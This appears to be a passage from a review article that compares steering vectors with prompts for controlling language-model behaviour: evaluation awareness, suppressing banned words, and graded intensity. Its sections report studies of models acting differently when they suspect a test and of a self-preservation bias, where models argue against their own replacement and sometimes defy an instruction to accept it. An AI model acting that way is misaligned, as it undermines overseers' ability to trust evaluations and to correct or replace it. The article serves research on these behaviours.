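| BBH (reasoning) | 63.2 | 0.9 | 61.0 | 37.9 |
| SG-Bench (safety, with jailbreaks) | 19.8 | 0.4 | 15.7 | 6.8 |
| SG-Bench (safety, multiple choice) | 18.9 | 0.0 | 18.5 | 0.1 |
| WildChat (real users' messages) | 14.8 | 0.2 | 7.6 | 0.9 |

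The plain denial reduced the symbol to under 1% of answers on every set, while the vector left it on most MMLU and TruthfulQA answers. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that vectors did worse than prompts. But the vector beat the deployment prompt on all 14 sets, so researchers who had tried only that prompt could have reported that steering outperformed prompting.

The deployment prompt probably failed because it was a poor prompt. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a company can evaluate a model it has already deployed, so the model could accept the statement and still treat a multiple-choice question as a test. Prompting with six different words fixed the problem.

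The denial also did less damage, leaving accuracy on MMLU, BBH and TruthfulQA within half a point of its original level. The researchers tuned the vector on StrategyQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions. At the strength they chose, the share of answers with the symbol fell from 98.1% to 46.6%, and accuracy fell by 0.2 points. A slightly stronger edit at the same layers reduced the share to 29.6%, but accuracy fell by 7.4 points.

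The 0.2-point loss may be partly due to chance. Each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 2 points, and steering at the same strength in neighboring groups of layers lowered accuracy by 3.4 and 4.8 points. The tuning also transferred poorly. The vector more than halved the symbol's frequency on StrategyQA but cut it by only 9 points on MMLU.

The vector may be weak partly because it averages statements about talking to real users or evaluators, whereas the model mostly put the symbol on questions that looked like exam questions. The researchers also used the same direction to predict, just before the model began to reason, which answers would contain the symbol, and it did no better than chance overall. The vector may therefore have worked more like a strong version of the deployment prompt than like a way to turn off whatever the model had recognized.

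Donnelly and colleagues also made a vector by contrasting the denial with "You are currently undergoing capability evaluation." At its best setting within the accuracy limit, that vector reduced how often the symbol appeared on StrategyQA only from 98.2% to 80.5%. Given as a prompt, the same denial nearly eliminated the symbol on every set of questions they tried. A vector made from one pair of sentences is noisy, but the difference between prompting with the denial and steering with it is still striking.

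The experiment favors prompts in one respect. The synthetic documents taught the model a rule that depended on whether it was being evaluated, and some of its later training examples had a system prompt announcing an evaluation. The denial directly addressed that condition, and the model evidently accepted it. A model that had learned from experience to disregard such statements might not. The result is strong evidence that a well-chosen sentence can outperform a steering vector when the model accepts the sentence as true, but it doesn't show how the two compare otherwise.

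### When suppression doesn't reveal worse behavior

If a model hides a bad habit because it suspects a test, suppressing the suspicion should make the habit more visible. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested this on the tendency to resist replacement in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. They showed each model the test scores of two AI systems and asked whether a company should switch to the better one. The model answered once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of 1,000 scenarios in which the model argued for whichever system it was playing.

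Suppressing evaluation awareness didn't raise this rate in either of the two models they steered.

| | No steering | Awareness suppressed | Awareness increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B | 56.7% | 56.2% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 33.2% | 22.4% | 27.0% |

Migliarini and colleagues take this as a sign that the bias is real and that the models weren't hiding more of it. The Nemotron result is clearer, because Qwen's unsteered rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 15 points. But Nemotron's output contained phrases about being tested only 0.8% of the time before suppression and 0.7% after, so either the model had little awareness of being tested or the vector didn't suppress it. Steering the other way lowered the bias by 17 points, so the direction does have some influence on the decision.

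A prompt had a similar effect on the Qwen model. Adding "This is an evaluation" lowered its self-preservation rate by 13.5 points, compared with 6.2 points for steering toward evaluation awareness. The rate varied too much between runs to rank the two methods on these figures. The same sentence had almost no effect on a version of the model that answers without extended reasoning, where the rate went from 76.6% to 78.7%.

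Self-preservation is a habit that can survive an instruction to stop. When the researchers told the non-reasoning Qwen model to accept replacement, its self-preservation rate fell from 76.6% to 32.1%. A scenario counts toward this rate only if the model defends itself while playing the system in use, so the model disobeyed the instruction in at least 32.1% of scenarios.

Migliarini and colleagues interpret this as an objective that competes with the instruction. But wording clearly explains part of it, because a prompt to put the company's interests first left the rate at 48.3%, 16 points higher than the direct command did. Reasoning also matters, since the direct command reduced the reasoning version's rate to 3.2%. The non-reasoning model's remaining rate of about a third would be a good target for a steering vector, but the study steered evaluation awareness, not the bias itself.

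### Sycophancy and overlong reasoning

Sycophancy is a plausible case of competing training, since people tend to rate agreeable answers highly and developers train on such ratings. But the comparisons by Bas and Novak and by Heyman and Vandeputte measured how well each method increases sycophancy, and developers usually want to reduce it. Showing that a prompt or a vector can add flattery doesn't show that it can remove flattery nobody requested.

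Steering to reduce sycophancy could also change other habits. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering gpt-oss-20b with features related to sycophancy raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering with features related to scheming. Models fine-tuned to be more sycophantic also seemed better at detecting signs of evaluation. If the reverse also holds, a vector that reduces sycophancy might make a model worse at detecting tests. A developer would then struggle to tell whether the model had become more honest with users or had only stopped trying to please its testers.

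Overlong reasoning is another habit that training instills and further training can reduce. When Donnelly and colleagues trained their model not to mention evaluation, its output also became shorter. The median length fell from 875 to 408 tokens on MMLU and from 3,728 to 1,037 on WildChat, while MMLU accuracy fell from 91.5% to 89.0%. So the original model wrote far more than most MMLU questions needed. Their system prompts about evaluation and deployment made little difference to length, though none included an instruction to be brief.

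A comparison between a "think briefly" instruction and a brevity vector would have to measure biases such as self-preservation, as well as tokens and accuracy. When Migliarini and colleagues set gpt-oss-20b to low reasoning effort, its self-preservation rate was 69.8%, compared with 37.9% at high effort. Turning reasoning off in Qwen3-8B raised the rate from 41.6% to 85.6%. A vector that suppresses hesitation and reconsideration could save tokens but bring back a bias that the reconsideration had been correcting. An instruction might do the same, or it might still allow long answers to the questions that need them.

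### Lowering a trait that is strong by default

Zeng and colleagues sorted their 53 traits by how strongly each model showed them without steering and how much they rose under it, on a 100-point scale:

- A natural trait scored at least 70 without steering and rose by no more than 10 points.
- A steerable trait scored below 70 and rose by at least 10.
- An intractable trait scored below 70 and rose by no more than 10, or the researchers couldn't get the examples needed to make a vector.

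| | Natural | Steerable | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 28 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 29 | 18 | 6 |

All nine traits related to carrying out tasks were natural in both models, and so were six of the 17 traits relevant to therapy, including empathy and trustworthiness. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results marked all six therapy traits as desirable. The models therefore behaved mostly well by default, at least when answering single questions.

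The method can't show that natural traits resist steering, because the researchers used only positive coefficients, which push toward a trait. A trait that already scores 92 can rise by at most 8 points, so it counts as natural however powerful its vector is. Whether a negative coefficient would lower such a trait's score to 40 remains untested.

Zeng and colleagues come closer to testing this in their experiments with two vectors at once. When they steered Qwen3-8B toward both a natural trait and a steerable one, the steerable trait sometimes collapsed, but the two never collapsed together. This suggests that natural traits are hard to displace. But the natural trait also had its own vector supporting it, which someone trying to remove the trait would not add.

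Other evidence shows that steering can weaken a strong default. Models refused nearly all harmful requests before Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction. Donnelly and colleagues' vector cut a habit from 98% of answers to 47%. Such reductions may need large coefficients, as Bigelow and colleagues' formula illustrates. Suppose one unit of steering changes the log-odds of a behavior by 2. A behavior that starts at −2 rises from 12% to 50% with one unit. A habit that starts at +3 falls only from 95% to 73% with one unit, and to 27% with two. If damage grows with the coefficient, removing a strong habit will do more damage than adding a weak one, even with an equally good vector.

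### A test of vectors against the best prompts

A decisive experiment would start with a habit that is strong in the unsteered model and that researchers can measure without a judge's opinion, like the symbol in Donnelly and colleagues' model. They would then write many prompts of several kinds:

- statements about the situation, such as "no one is evaluating you"
- direct commands, such as "leave out the symbol even if this is a test"
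- explanations of why the habit is unhelpful
- examples of answers without the habit

An automatic optimizer would improve the best prompts of each kind. The vectors would get the same number of trials and the same limits on side effects. The researchers would compare both methods on new questions of a different type. The gap between StrategyQA and MMLU shows why the type should differ. Random vectors of equal length would show how much of any reduction comes from disturbing the model in general. Commands that name the symbol may draw attention to it, so some prompts should describe the wanted answer without naming what to leave out.

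Which prompts fail would help identify the cause. If some rewording works as well as the vector, the original instruction was a poor prompt. If statements about the situation fail but direct commands work, the model probably isn't treating the statements as true. If every kind of prompt fails and a vector succeeds within the same limits, competing training is the best explanation, and steering has a real advantage. Donnelly and colleagues' model probably wouldn't produce that last result, because a one-sentence prompt already works on it. A better candidate is a model trained on many conversations in which testers falsely deny that they are testing.

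Interventions on evaluation awareness should also aim to match the model's rate of a behavior in real use, which isn't always the lowest possible rate. On WildChat's real messages, Donnelly and colleagues' model added the symbol 14.8% of the time without intervention, 0.2% after the denial and 0.9% with the vector. Some of those messages may look like tests, but if 14.8% is the true rate in use, both methods lowered it too far, and the weaker deployment prompt came closest at 7.6%.

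## Do instructions not to mention something backfire, and does steering avoid it?

A prompt usually has to name a word to forbid it. The instruction "do not mention bananas" adds the word "bananas" to the text from which the model predicts its answer, and words in a prompt often reappear in the answer. The instruction backfires if naming the word has a stronger effect than the "do not". A steering vector could weaken the concept without adding the word to the prompt, so suppression seems like a task where steering would outperform prompting. Backfiring instructions could affect many developers, since about 31% of the prompts that *Prompts in the Wild* (2026) collected from software code contain at least one negative instruction.

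### From white bears to pink elephants

The idea that instructions not to mention something can backfire comes from psychology. In 1987 Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people to try not to think of a white bear and to signal whenever they did. When these people were later free to think about anything, they reported the bear more often than people who had never tried to suppress it. Psychologists call this ironic rebound. Wegner later proposed that suppression needs both an effortful search for other thoughts and a process that monitors for the unwanted one. The monitoring keeps the unwanted thought close to mind, so it returns when the effort stops.

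The evidence that suppressed thoughts rebound is weaker than the idea's fame suggests. In *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, Niczyporuk (2025) reviewed the research and found that suppression usually works while people are attempting it, except perhaps when they are occupied with another task. As for the later rebound, 18% of the results in one meta-analysis and 46% in another showed the opposite effect. In the second, the rebound effect was no longer statistically significant after correcting for bias toward striking results from small studies.

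In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar effect in chatbots. Their system prompt told the chatbot to avoid one topic, the "Pink Elephant", and to discuss another instead. In one example, a chatbot that advises on British universities must not bring up American ones. They built conversations that led toward the forbidden topic and had GPT-4 judge whether the chatbot's next reply mentioned it.

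| Replies that mentioned the topic | No ban | Ban in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

The ban backfired only on the smallest model, by 3 percentage points with a stated uncertainty of 1.3. The judge counted any direct or indirect mention, so a refusal such as "I can't discuss American universities" may have counted as a failure. When Castricato and colleagues fine-tuned the two OpenHermes models to obey such bans, their failure rates fell to 17% and 15%, even though the test topics didn't appear in training. This suggests that the original models had too little training in following bans and that naming a topic doesn't make failure inevitable.

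### When a ban fails

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how often a model says a banned word, depending on how likely it was to say that word without the ban. The study used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 2,500 prompts that each had one natural single-word answer, such as "The capital of France is". The prompts covered idioms, facts, common sense, creative descriptions and surreal scenes. Each asked for exactly one word, with or without a ban on the natural answer. Rana sampled 16 answers per prompt under the ban, 40,000 in all.

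Semantic pressure, or P₀, is the probability that the model's answer starts with the word when nothing forbids it:

P₀ = Σ P(v) · P(the word ends after v)

The sum runs over spellings v of the word that differ in capitalization and spacing. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90 and "PARIS" 0.03, and ends the word there 98% of the time, then P₀ is 0.93 × 0.98, or about 0.91. The second factor keeps "Parisian" from counting as "Paris".

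Rana fitted a curve for the probability p that an answer contains the forbidden word despite the ban:

p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76·P₀), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

For a word with P₀ = 0.1, the sum in brackets is −2.95 + 0.276 = −2.674, and p is 1 / (1 + 14.5), or about 6%. For a word with P₀ = 0.95, the sum is −0.328, and p is 1 / (1 + 1.39), or about 42%. A ban on the word the model is most likely to produce therefore often fails, but it still cuts the word's frequency by more than half.

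On this curve, a ban backfires only for words the model was very unlikely to use. At P₀ = 0.01 the curve gives 5%, five times the original probability, and it equals P₀ at about 6%. That exact crossing point is unreliable because individual prompts vary widely around the curve. But the measured changes in probability also show that bans on unlikely words achieve little. Rana called a prompt a failure if the model's most likely answer under the ban contained the word. Among the 1,004 prompts with P₀ below 0.2, the ban lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.02 in the 942 successes and raised it by an average of 0.41 in the 62 failures, so the changes roughly cancel across the whole group.

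Naming a banned word can make a model more likely to use it, an effect psychologists call priming, but this explains only a minority of failed bans. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of the 624 failures and in 13% of the 1,876 successes. In another 40% of failures, the ban lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not by enough to prevent the word. In the remaining 33%, it lowered the probability only slightly or not at all.

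Most failures are better described as suppression that never takes effect. Rana decoded the residual stream after each of the model's 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, to see which word the model would have produced at that point. The forbidden word had almost no probability until layer 22. Between layers 22 and 27, its probability rose in both failures and successes, but in successes it then fell again.

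A word's logit is the score that determines its probability. Each layer's attention step and the feed-forward network after it add to or subtract from that score. For prompts with P₀ of at least 0.8, the last feed-forward network added 12.4 to the forbidden word's logit in failures and 9.7 in successes. The last attention step subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. Without the ban, these contributions were nearly identical in the two groups.

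Rana then replaced the model's activations under the ban with those from the same prompt without it, one layer at a time. When the model had obeyed the ban, this raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38, so the late layers had been suppressing the word. When the model had broken the ban, it lowered the probability by up to 0.15, which suggests that the ban had primed the word in some of those cases. Replacing activations in layers 0 to 17 had almost no effect.

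The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures but also in 93% of successes, so this pattern doesn't support the more intuitive explanation that the word primes the model to use it. The first version of the study lacked the comparison with successes and contained several measurement errors. Rana corrected the errors and reran every experiment.

The study covers only one model and an unusually hard task. A model told not to write "Paris" has no other correct one-word answer. In a paragraph it could write "the French capital" instead, so bans probably fail less often in ordinary writing.

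### Does the forbidden concept stay active?

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, looked for rebound in nine models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. Their dataset, ReboundBench, has 5,000 prompts that introduce a topic, forbid a word and then insert other text, up to 1,024 tokens long. They compared the forbidden word's probability after each insertion with its average after the longest ones. If the probability is 1/64 soon after the ban and 1/256 after the longest insertions, the rebound is log₂(1/64) − log₂(1/256) = 2 bits.

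Most models showed rebound soon after being told not to mention a topic. The rebound was strongest when the added text was about the topic and weakest when the added text repeated what came before. GPT-OSS-20B showed little rebound or even the reverse. Disabling attention heads one at a time showed that about 15 to 20 of them, mostly in the middle layers, accounted for at least 80% of the effect.

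However, this measure can't show that forbidding a word is worse than leaving it out. A word is generally more likely to recur just after it appears than a thousand tokens later, so a model that completely ignored "do not mention" could also show rebound. Several of the models, including GPT-2 Small and Pythia-410M, are base models, which had no training in following instructions.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, compared prompts that forbid a concept with prompts that don't mention it. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 136 writing tasks covering 17 concepts; one task, for example, was to describe an arctic environment. The model named the concept in 48.3% of answers when the prompt asked for it, in 10.0% when the prompt didn't mention it, and in none when the prompt forbade it.

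The forbidden concept was still easy to detect in the model's activations. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that estimate from activations whether a concept is present. At the layer with the largest difference, probes on the tokens linked to the concept gave an average score of 0.07 when the prompt didn't mention the concept and 0.88 when the prompt forbade it. Overall, a forbidden concept was somewhat harder to recover than a requested one, but much easier to recover than one the prompt didn't mention. The strong form of Wegner's theory would predict that a forbidden concept is more active than even a requested one.

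Some of this is unsurprising, because a probe should detect the concept of a white bear when the prompt contains "do not mention white bear". But the concept also stayed recoverable when the ban only described it, as a large white arctic mammal. The answers were only slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than when the prompt left it out, with a similarity score 0.012 higher. When the ban concerned self-harm, for example, answers often turned to crisis management and safety planning.

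Newer models may be better at keeping such traces out of their answers. In Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers had Claude models write out a sentence while trying not to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Most of the models still represented the word more strongly than at baseline, though less strongly than when told to think about it. Traces of the word lasted to the final layer in the Claude 3 models, but in Claude Opus 4.1 they had faded to baseline by then and so had essentially no effect on the output.

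### Steering can backfire too

Steering can also backfire if the vector is made from an instruction not to mention something. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) made difference-of-means vectors from the same requests with and without an added instruction. When the instruction forbade a word, the vector made that word more likely. They fixed this by subtracting a vector made from an instruction to include the word.

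Subtracting a vector made from a request for a word helps because it reverses the effect of naming the word, whereas a written ban has to outweigh that effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that naming the word adds 3 to its logit, asking for it adds another 2, and forbidding it subtracts 2. A vector made from the ban then adds 3 − 2 = 1, which promotes the word. A vector made from the request adds 3 + 2 = 5, so subtracting it lowers the logit by 5.

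On Phi-3 Mini and Gemma-2-2B-it, subtracting these vectors made forbidden words less frequent, whether or not the prompt banned them. In one case, the user asked for the steps to document something in a business program and told the model not to use the word "step". The model still wrote "following these steps" without steering, but wrote about a "comprehensive guide" with it. This is good evidence that steering can strengthen a plain ban, though a better prompt might have done so too.

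Single words are also awkward targets for steering. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out that an answer that refuses and one that doesn't, both to the same question, make a natural pair for a difference of means. A word such as "bank" has no equally natural pair, so the paper uses lists of clues instead. For example, "money, finance, teller, account" suggests "bank", and "money, finance, bonds, reserve" suggests "treasury".

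Subtracting a vector can also promote words unrelated to the target, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) explains. Suppose a publishing concept adds 2 to the logit of "editor" and −1 to that of "granite". Subtracting three times its contribution lowers the logit of "editor" by 6 but raises that of "granite" by 3, so "granite" may start to appear where it is irrelevant. Subtracting only the positive contributions avoids this. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) instead adjusts the steering strength to how strongly the concept seems to be present. It could steer strongly away from bananas in a text about a monkey's breakfast while keeping unrelated text coherent.

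### Prompting, steering and blocking in a game of Taboo

In the game of Taboo, a player describes a target word for another player to guess, without using certain forbidden words. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) had Gemma-3-4B play it with 194 Italian cards. The prompt for the ordinary ban listed the forbidden words and also excluded words with the same root.

For steering, the prompt left out the forbidden words. For each one, the researchers ran the model on the Italian for "The forbidden word is" followed by the word, and picked the sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature that was most active on it. They then steered away from the average of these features while the model wrote its description.

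Token blocking acts on the output instead. It sets the logits of forbidden tokens to minus infinity before the model picks each token, so their probability is zero. Two language models then judged the descriptions by guessing the target, and a guess counted as correct if the target's first token was among the judge's ten most likely answers.

| | Followed the rules | Guessed by Gemma-3-4B | Guessed by gpt-oss-20b |
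|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 34.0% | 24.7% | 9.3% |
| SAE steering | 55.7% | 21.1% | 5.7% |
| Prompting | 91.2% | 11.3% | 3.6% |
| Blocked tokens | 98.5% | 17.5% | 7.7% |

The written ban on certain words didn't backfire. It cut the share of descriptions with an exact forbidden word from 52.1% to 2.6%, while steering cut it only to 31.4%. With prompting, gpt-oss-20b followed the rules 97.4% of the time when it could reason first and 72.2% when it couldn't.

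Averaging the features probably weakened steering. If a card has five forbidden words and their features are perpendicular directions of length 1, their average has a component of only 1/5 along each. An edit of 10 times that average therefore moves the activations only 2 units away from each concept. But the results may also make steering look better than it is, because a description in English can avoid an Italian word while still expressing the idea. Of the steered descriptions that people later tried to guess from, 45% had switched partly or wholly into another language, usually English, French or Spanish.

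Both judges guessed the target more often from steered descriptions than from prompted ones. Candussio and colleagues suggest that steering removes the forbidden words but keeps the associations needed for a good description, whereas prompting makes the model overcautious. But they scored all descriptions together, including the 44% of steered ones that broke the rules, and a forbidden word is usually an excellent clue. Suppose the Gemma judge guessed the target from a third of the rule-breaking descriptions and from 11.3% of the others, the same rate as for prompted descriptions. The average would be about 21%, so rule-breaking alone could explain steering's whole advantage.

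People also guessed correctly more often from steered descriptions (31.0%) than from prompted ones (23.4%). These percentages are consistent with 9 correct guesses out of 29 and 15 out of 64, too few to establish a difference. The prompted descriptions also came from both models, while the steered ones all came from Gemma.

Token blocking has a more convincing advantage over prompting, because its descriptions followed the rules more often and made the target word easier to guess. But it can block too much. One card forbade the Italian exclamation "per la miseria". Since "per" and "la" are also ordinary words for "for" and "the", the software blocked 2,171 tokens, including many unrelated ones that began with the same letters. A second version let the model finish each word, checked it and went back only if the word was forbidden. On Gemma, this version followed the rules 96.4% of the time.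 In every failure, the model used the target word itself, which the software hadn't blocked.

### Other remedies for a ban that fails

Even when a written ban backfires, steering is the best choice only if it also beats the other remedies. The simplest of these is to tell the model what to do instead. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) tested this on models that simulate users with a given personality, such as a frugal one. The personality can influence the models' answers to unrelated questions. An instruction that gave the model a default for those questions contained this influence in 14 of 18 test conditions, compared with 5 for an instruction that only forbade it.

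The advantage of positive wording varies greatly between models. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) told coding agents to put a marker comment in every Python function they added or changed. Claude Sonnet 5 complied in 71.6% of sessions when the rule began with "Add" and in 17.3% when it prohibited changing a function without the comment. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 78.0% and 70.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study tested only one positive and one negative wording, so other differences between the two sentences may have affected compliance.

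These results don't show that naming a word backfires. Both of Tsuchida and colleagues' rules named the comment, and the developers wanted it to appear, so priming would have helped. Negation may not be the main difficulty. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026), one "avoid" instruction lowered compliance with an exact count by 20.5 points compared with a positive instruction, but another did almost as well as the positive instruction. Moving the target later in a positive instruction lowered compliance by 18.2 points.

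A prompt can also forbid a whole category. Rana suggests replacing a ban on "Paris" with "Do not mention any cities", but didn't test it. This should help when naming the word causes the failure, but probably not in the more common case where suppression is too weak. It would also forbid mentioning London, which the developer may want to allow. And the model's activations might still represent Paris, since Ramnauth and Scassellati could recover concepts even when the ban described them without naming them.

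An output filter checks the finished answer for the forbidden word and has the model try again if the word appears. If each attempt fails 42% of the time, as on Rana's curve at P₀ = 0.95, and attempts are independent, three in a row all fail only 7.4% of the time (0.42³). Retrying helps less with prompts that nearly always fail, but the filter can still withhold the answer. Unlike steering, a filter needs no access to activations.

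Without any of these remedies, an instruction not to mention something can still work better than a steering vector. In tests of RePS, the training method Wu recommends for more robust vectors, prompts suppressed concepts better than vectors did, as long as nobody contradicted the prompts.

### Where steering has the best case

The case for steering is strongest for ideas and tendencies, because software can't easily check for them. Blocking tokens can keep "hopeless" out of an answer, but the model can still suggest in other words that nothing will improve. Filtering out that idea would require another model to judge each answer. Tendencies such as flattery also suit steering better than individual words do, because the same question can have a flattering answer and a plain one, and the steering vector can be computed from the difference between them.

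In Donnelly and colleagues' experiment, software could have blocked the symbol completely, but the model would still have recognized tests. Changing that recognition requires a method that acts on more than the symbol, such as a steering vector or, as it turned out, a better prompt.

Some concepts are poor targets for steering, though. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that a model may have to keep a forbidden concept active to avoid it. A vector that weakened the concept of self-harm might make a model less likely to mention it, but also less likely to detect when a user is in danger. Flattery or a gloomy tone is a safer target, because good answers rarely require it.

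## Is a steering coefficient a better intensity control than words or numbers?

Suppression aims to eliminate a behavior, but developers often want a moderate amount of it. A tutoring program might need to sound slightly disappointed by a careless mistake, and a researcher studying flattery might want answers with several levels of it. A prompt can specify the amount with a word such as "slightly" or a number such as 3 out of 10. A steering coefficient can take any value, which may give better control, but only if the intensity of the behavior closely follows the coefficient.

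### What good graded control requires

A good intensity control has a wide range, with clearly different answers at its lowest and highest settings. It is monotonic, so raising the setting never weakens the trait. It is accurate at intermediate settings, so a request for 40 gives an intensity of about 40. Answers to different questions should show the trait about equally strongly at the same setting, and they should stay relevant and readable at every setting.

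A control can meet some of these requirements and fail others. In an invented example, requests for 20, 40, 60 and 80 give average trait scores of 50, 52, 54 and 56. The correlation between requests and results is 1, but the range is only 6 points and the average error is 18. If the results were 30, 50, 70 and 90, the correlation would still be 1, and each average would be 10 points too high, which is easy to correct by asking for 10 less.

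Averages can also hide large differences between answers. An average of 40 could come from ten answers that each score 40, or from four that score 100 and six that score 0.

### Calibrated phrases against calibrated vectors

In *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark around most of these requirements. It has 1,500 questions and five attributes: anger, happiness, formality, understandability and conciseness. Each method had to produce answers at ten levels of an attribute. GPT-4 judged which of two answers was more intense, and the researchers used the Elo system to turn these comparisons into ratings. For conciseness, they counted words instead.

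They calculated the error as

error = (1/n) Σ |r_c − r*_c|, with r*_c = R_min + (c / (n − 1)) (R_max − R_min)

Here n is the number of levels, r_c is the average rating of the answers at level c, and r*_c is the rating that level should have if the levels are evenly spaced from R_min to R_max. Because the formula averages the ratings at each level, the researchers measured consistency separately, as the standard deviation of those ratings.

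The prompts used graded phrases, such as "slightly relaxed" and "extremely enraged" for anger. The steering vectors came from a method called representation engineering. The researchers calibrated both methods by trying 20 phrases or strengths and keeping the sequence that worked best on a separate set of questions.

They tested both methods on five attributes with Mistral 7B and Llama 2 at 7B and 13B, for a total of 15 comparisons. Prompting had the smaller error in 12 of them and the smaller standard deviation in 11. For happiness on the 13B model, the error was 0.32 with phrases and 1.68 with steering. Steering controlled length far more consistently, with standard deviations for conciseness of 0.76 to 0.92, compared with 2.68 to 3.62 for prompting. Relevance was about even, with steering ahead in nine comparisons.

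The phrases needed calibration as much as the strengths did. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a fixed set of adverbs such as "somewhat" and "very", its error for happiness rose from 0.45 to 1.76. Phrases chosen for their performance on other models gave an error of 1.25. The best phrases for different models sometimes came in different orders of intensity.

These models are old, and the benchmark covers only one kind of steering. But unlike most later studies of intensity, it allowed equal tuning of both methods' settings.

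### What readers notice as the coefficient rises

People can perceive graded steering, at least for some emotions. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, asked 190 people to rate texts from an uncensored variant of Llama 3 8B. They made a difference-of-means vector for each of six emotions from labeled Reddit comments, contrasting the target emotion with the others. They added it at every layer, with eight coefficients from 0 to 0.35. The raters scored each text from 0 to 7 for all six emotions and for comprehensibility. These are the average scores for texts steered toward disgust:

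| Coefficient | Disgust | Comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 5.83 |
| 0.05 | 0.78 | 5.86 |
| 0.10 | 1.32 | 5.87 |
| 0.15 | 1.98 | 5.70 |
| 0.20 | 3.21 | 4.97 |
| 0.25 | 4.54 | 4.66 |
| 0.30 | 4.60 | 3.47 |
| 0.35 | 4.86 | 2.77 |

The control is monotonic but very uneven. Raising the coefficient from 0.20 to 0.25 added 1.33 points of disgust, while the next step added 0.06 and lowered comprehensibility by 1.19 points. The useful range therefore ends at about 0.25. Diallo and colleagues recommend about 0.15 to keep the text clear, but that setting gives a disgust score of only 1.98 out of 7.

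Fear rose about as much as disgust, from 0.85 to 4.80. Anger, joy and sadness rose less and fell back slightly at the highest coefficient, as Bas and Novak saw with other traits. Surprise didn't rise, going from 1.47 to 1.18. A shortage of examples can't explain this, because the researchers had 5,839 comments expressing surprise and only 814 expressing fear.

Steering toward one emotion also raised others. At a coefficient of 0.25, texts steered toward anger scored 2.95 for anger, but also 2.57 for disgust and 1.98 for sadness. An automatic classifier mostly missed this mixture in the same texts, so studies that rely on classifiers may make steering look more selective than it is.

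Diallo and colleagues argue that prompts lack a precise control of this kind, but they didn't test any. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues tested prompts in *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025). They varied the strength of several methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and GPT-4o identified the emotion in each open-ended answer and rated the answer's fluency from 1 to 5.

| Method | Settings compared | Answers with the target emotion | Fluency |
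|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt | medium, high | 84.6%, 87.3% | 4.7, 4.6 |
| Vector at layers 16 and 17 | 3, 5 | 50.3%, 74.5% | 4.8, 4.3 |
| Vector at every layer | 0.55, 0.80 | 72.7%, 92.4% | 4.5, 2.4 |

The vectors look much more adjustable here, but the test measures intensity poorly. It counts an irritated answer and a furious one equally, as long as GPT-4o recognizes both as angry. The prompts already scored near the top at the medium setting. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also report that words such as "slightly" and "strongly" reliably changed the perceived tone.

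In a more direct test, five of the researchers compared answers from the same method at different strengths and picked the more emotional one. Higher coefficients consistently produced more emotional answers, while stronger prompts did so less reliably. This is modest evidence for steering, because the raters weren't independent and agreed only moderately.

Few-shot prompts also tended to overshoot. When the target was extraversion, nearly all answers on one personality test scored the maximum of 5. Examples of very extraverted answers apparently make a strong prompt but make moderate levels hard to reach. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that choosing the wording by measuring its effect would have helped, though perhaps not enough.

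### Sliders that scale a prompt's effect

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, built an intensity control that leaves the activations alone and changes the model's output probabilities. It is a form of contrastive decoding. For every new token, the software runs the model both with and without a phrase such as "be formal", and scales the difference between the two predictions:

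log p_λ(x) = log p(x | without) + λ [log p(x | with) − log p(x | without)]

Here x is a candidate for the next token and λ is the slider's value. The software then rescales the results so the probabilities add up to 1. At λ = 0 the phrase has no effect, and at λ = 1 the result is the same as with ordinary prompting.

Suppose a model can start an email only with "Dear" or "Hi". It picks "Dear" 20% of the time without the phrase (odds of 1 to 4) and 50% of the time with it (even odds), so the phrase multiplies the odds by 4. At λ = 2, the software multiplies the original odds by 4 twice, which gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. At λ = 0.5, it multiplies them by the square root of 4, which gives odds of 1 to 2, or 33%.

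The researchers compared contrastive decoding with numeric prompts such as "formality: 2/7" on Qwen3-8B, using 35 style attributes. A language model rated each answer's intensity from 1 to 7. An ideal control would raise this rating by one point for each step in the requested level. Contrastive decoding raised it by an average of 0.576 points per step and numeric prompts by 0.306, or about 3.5 and 1.8 points from the lowest setting to the highest.

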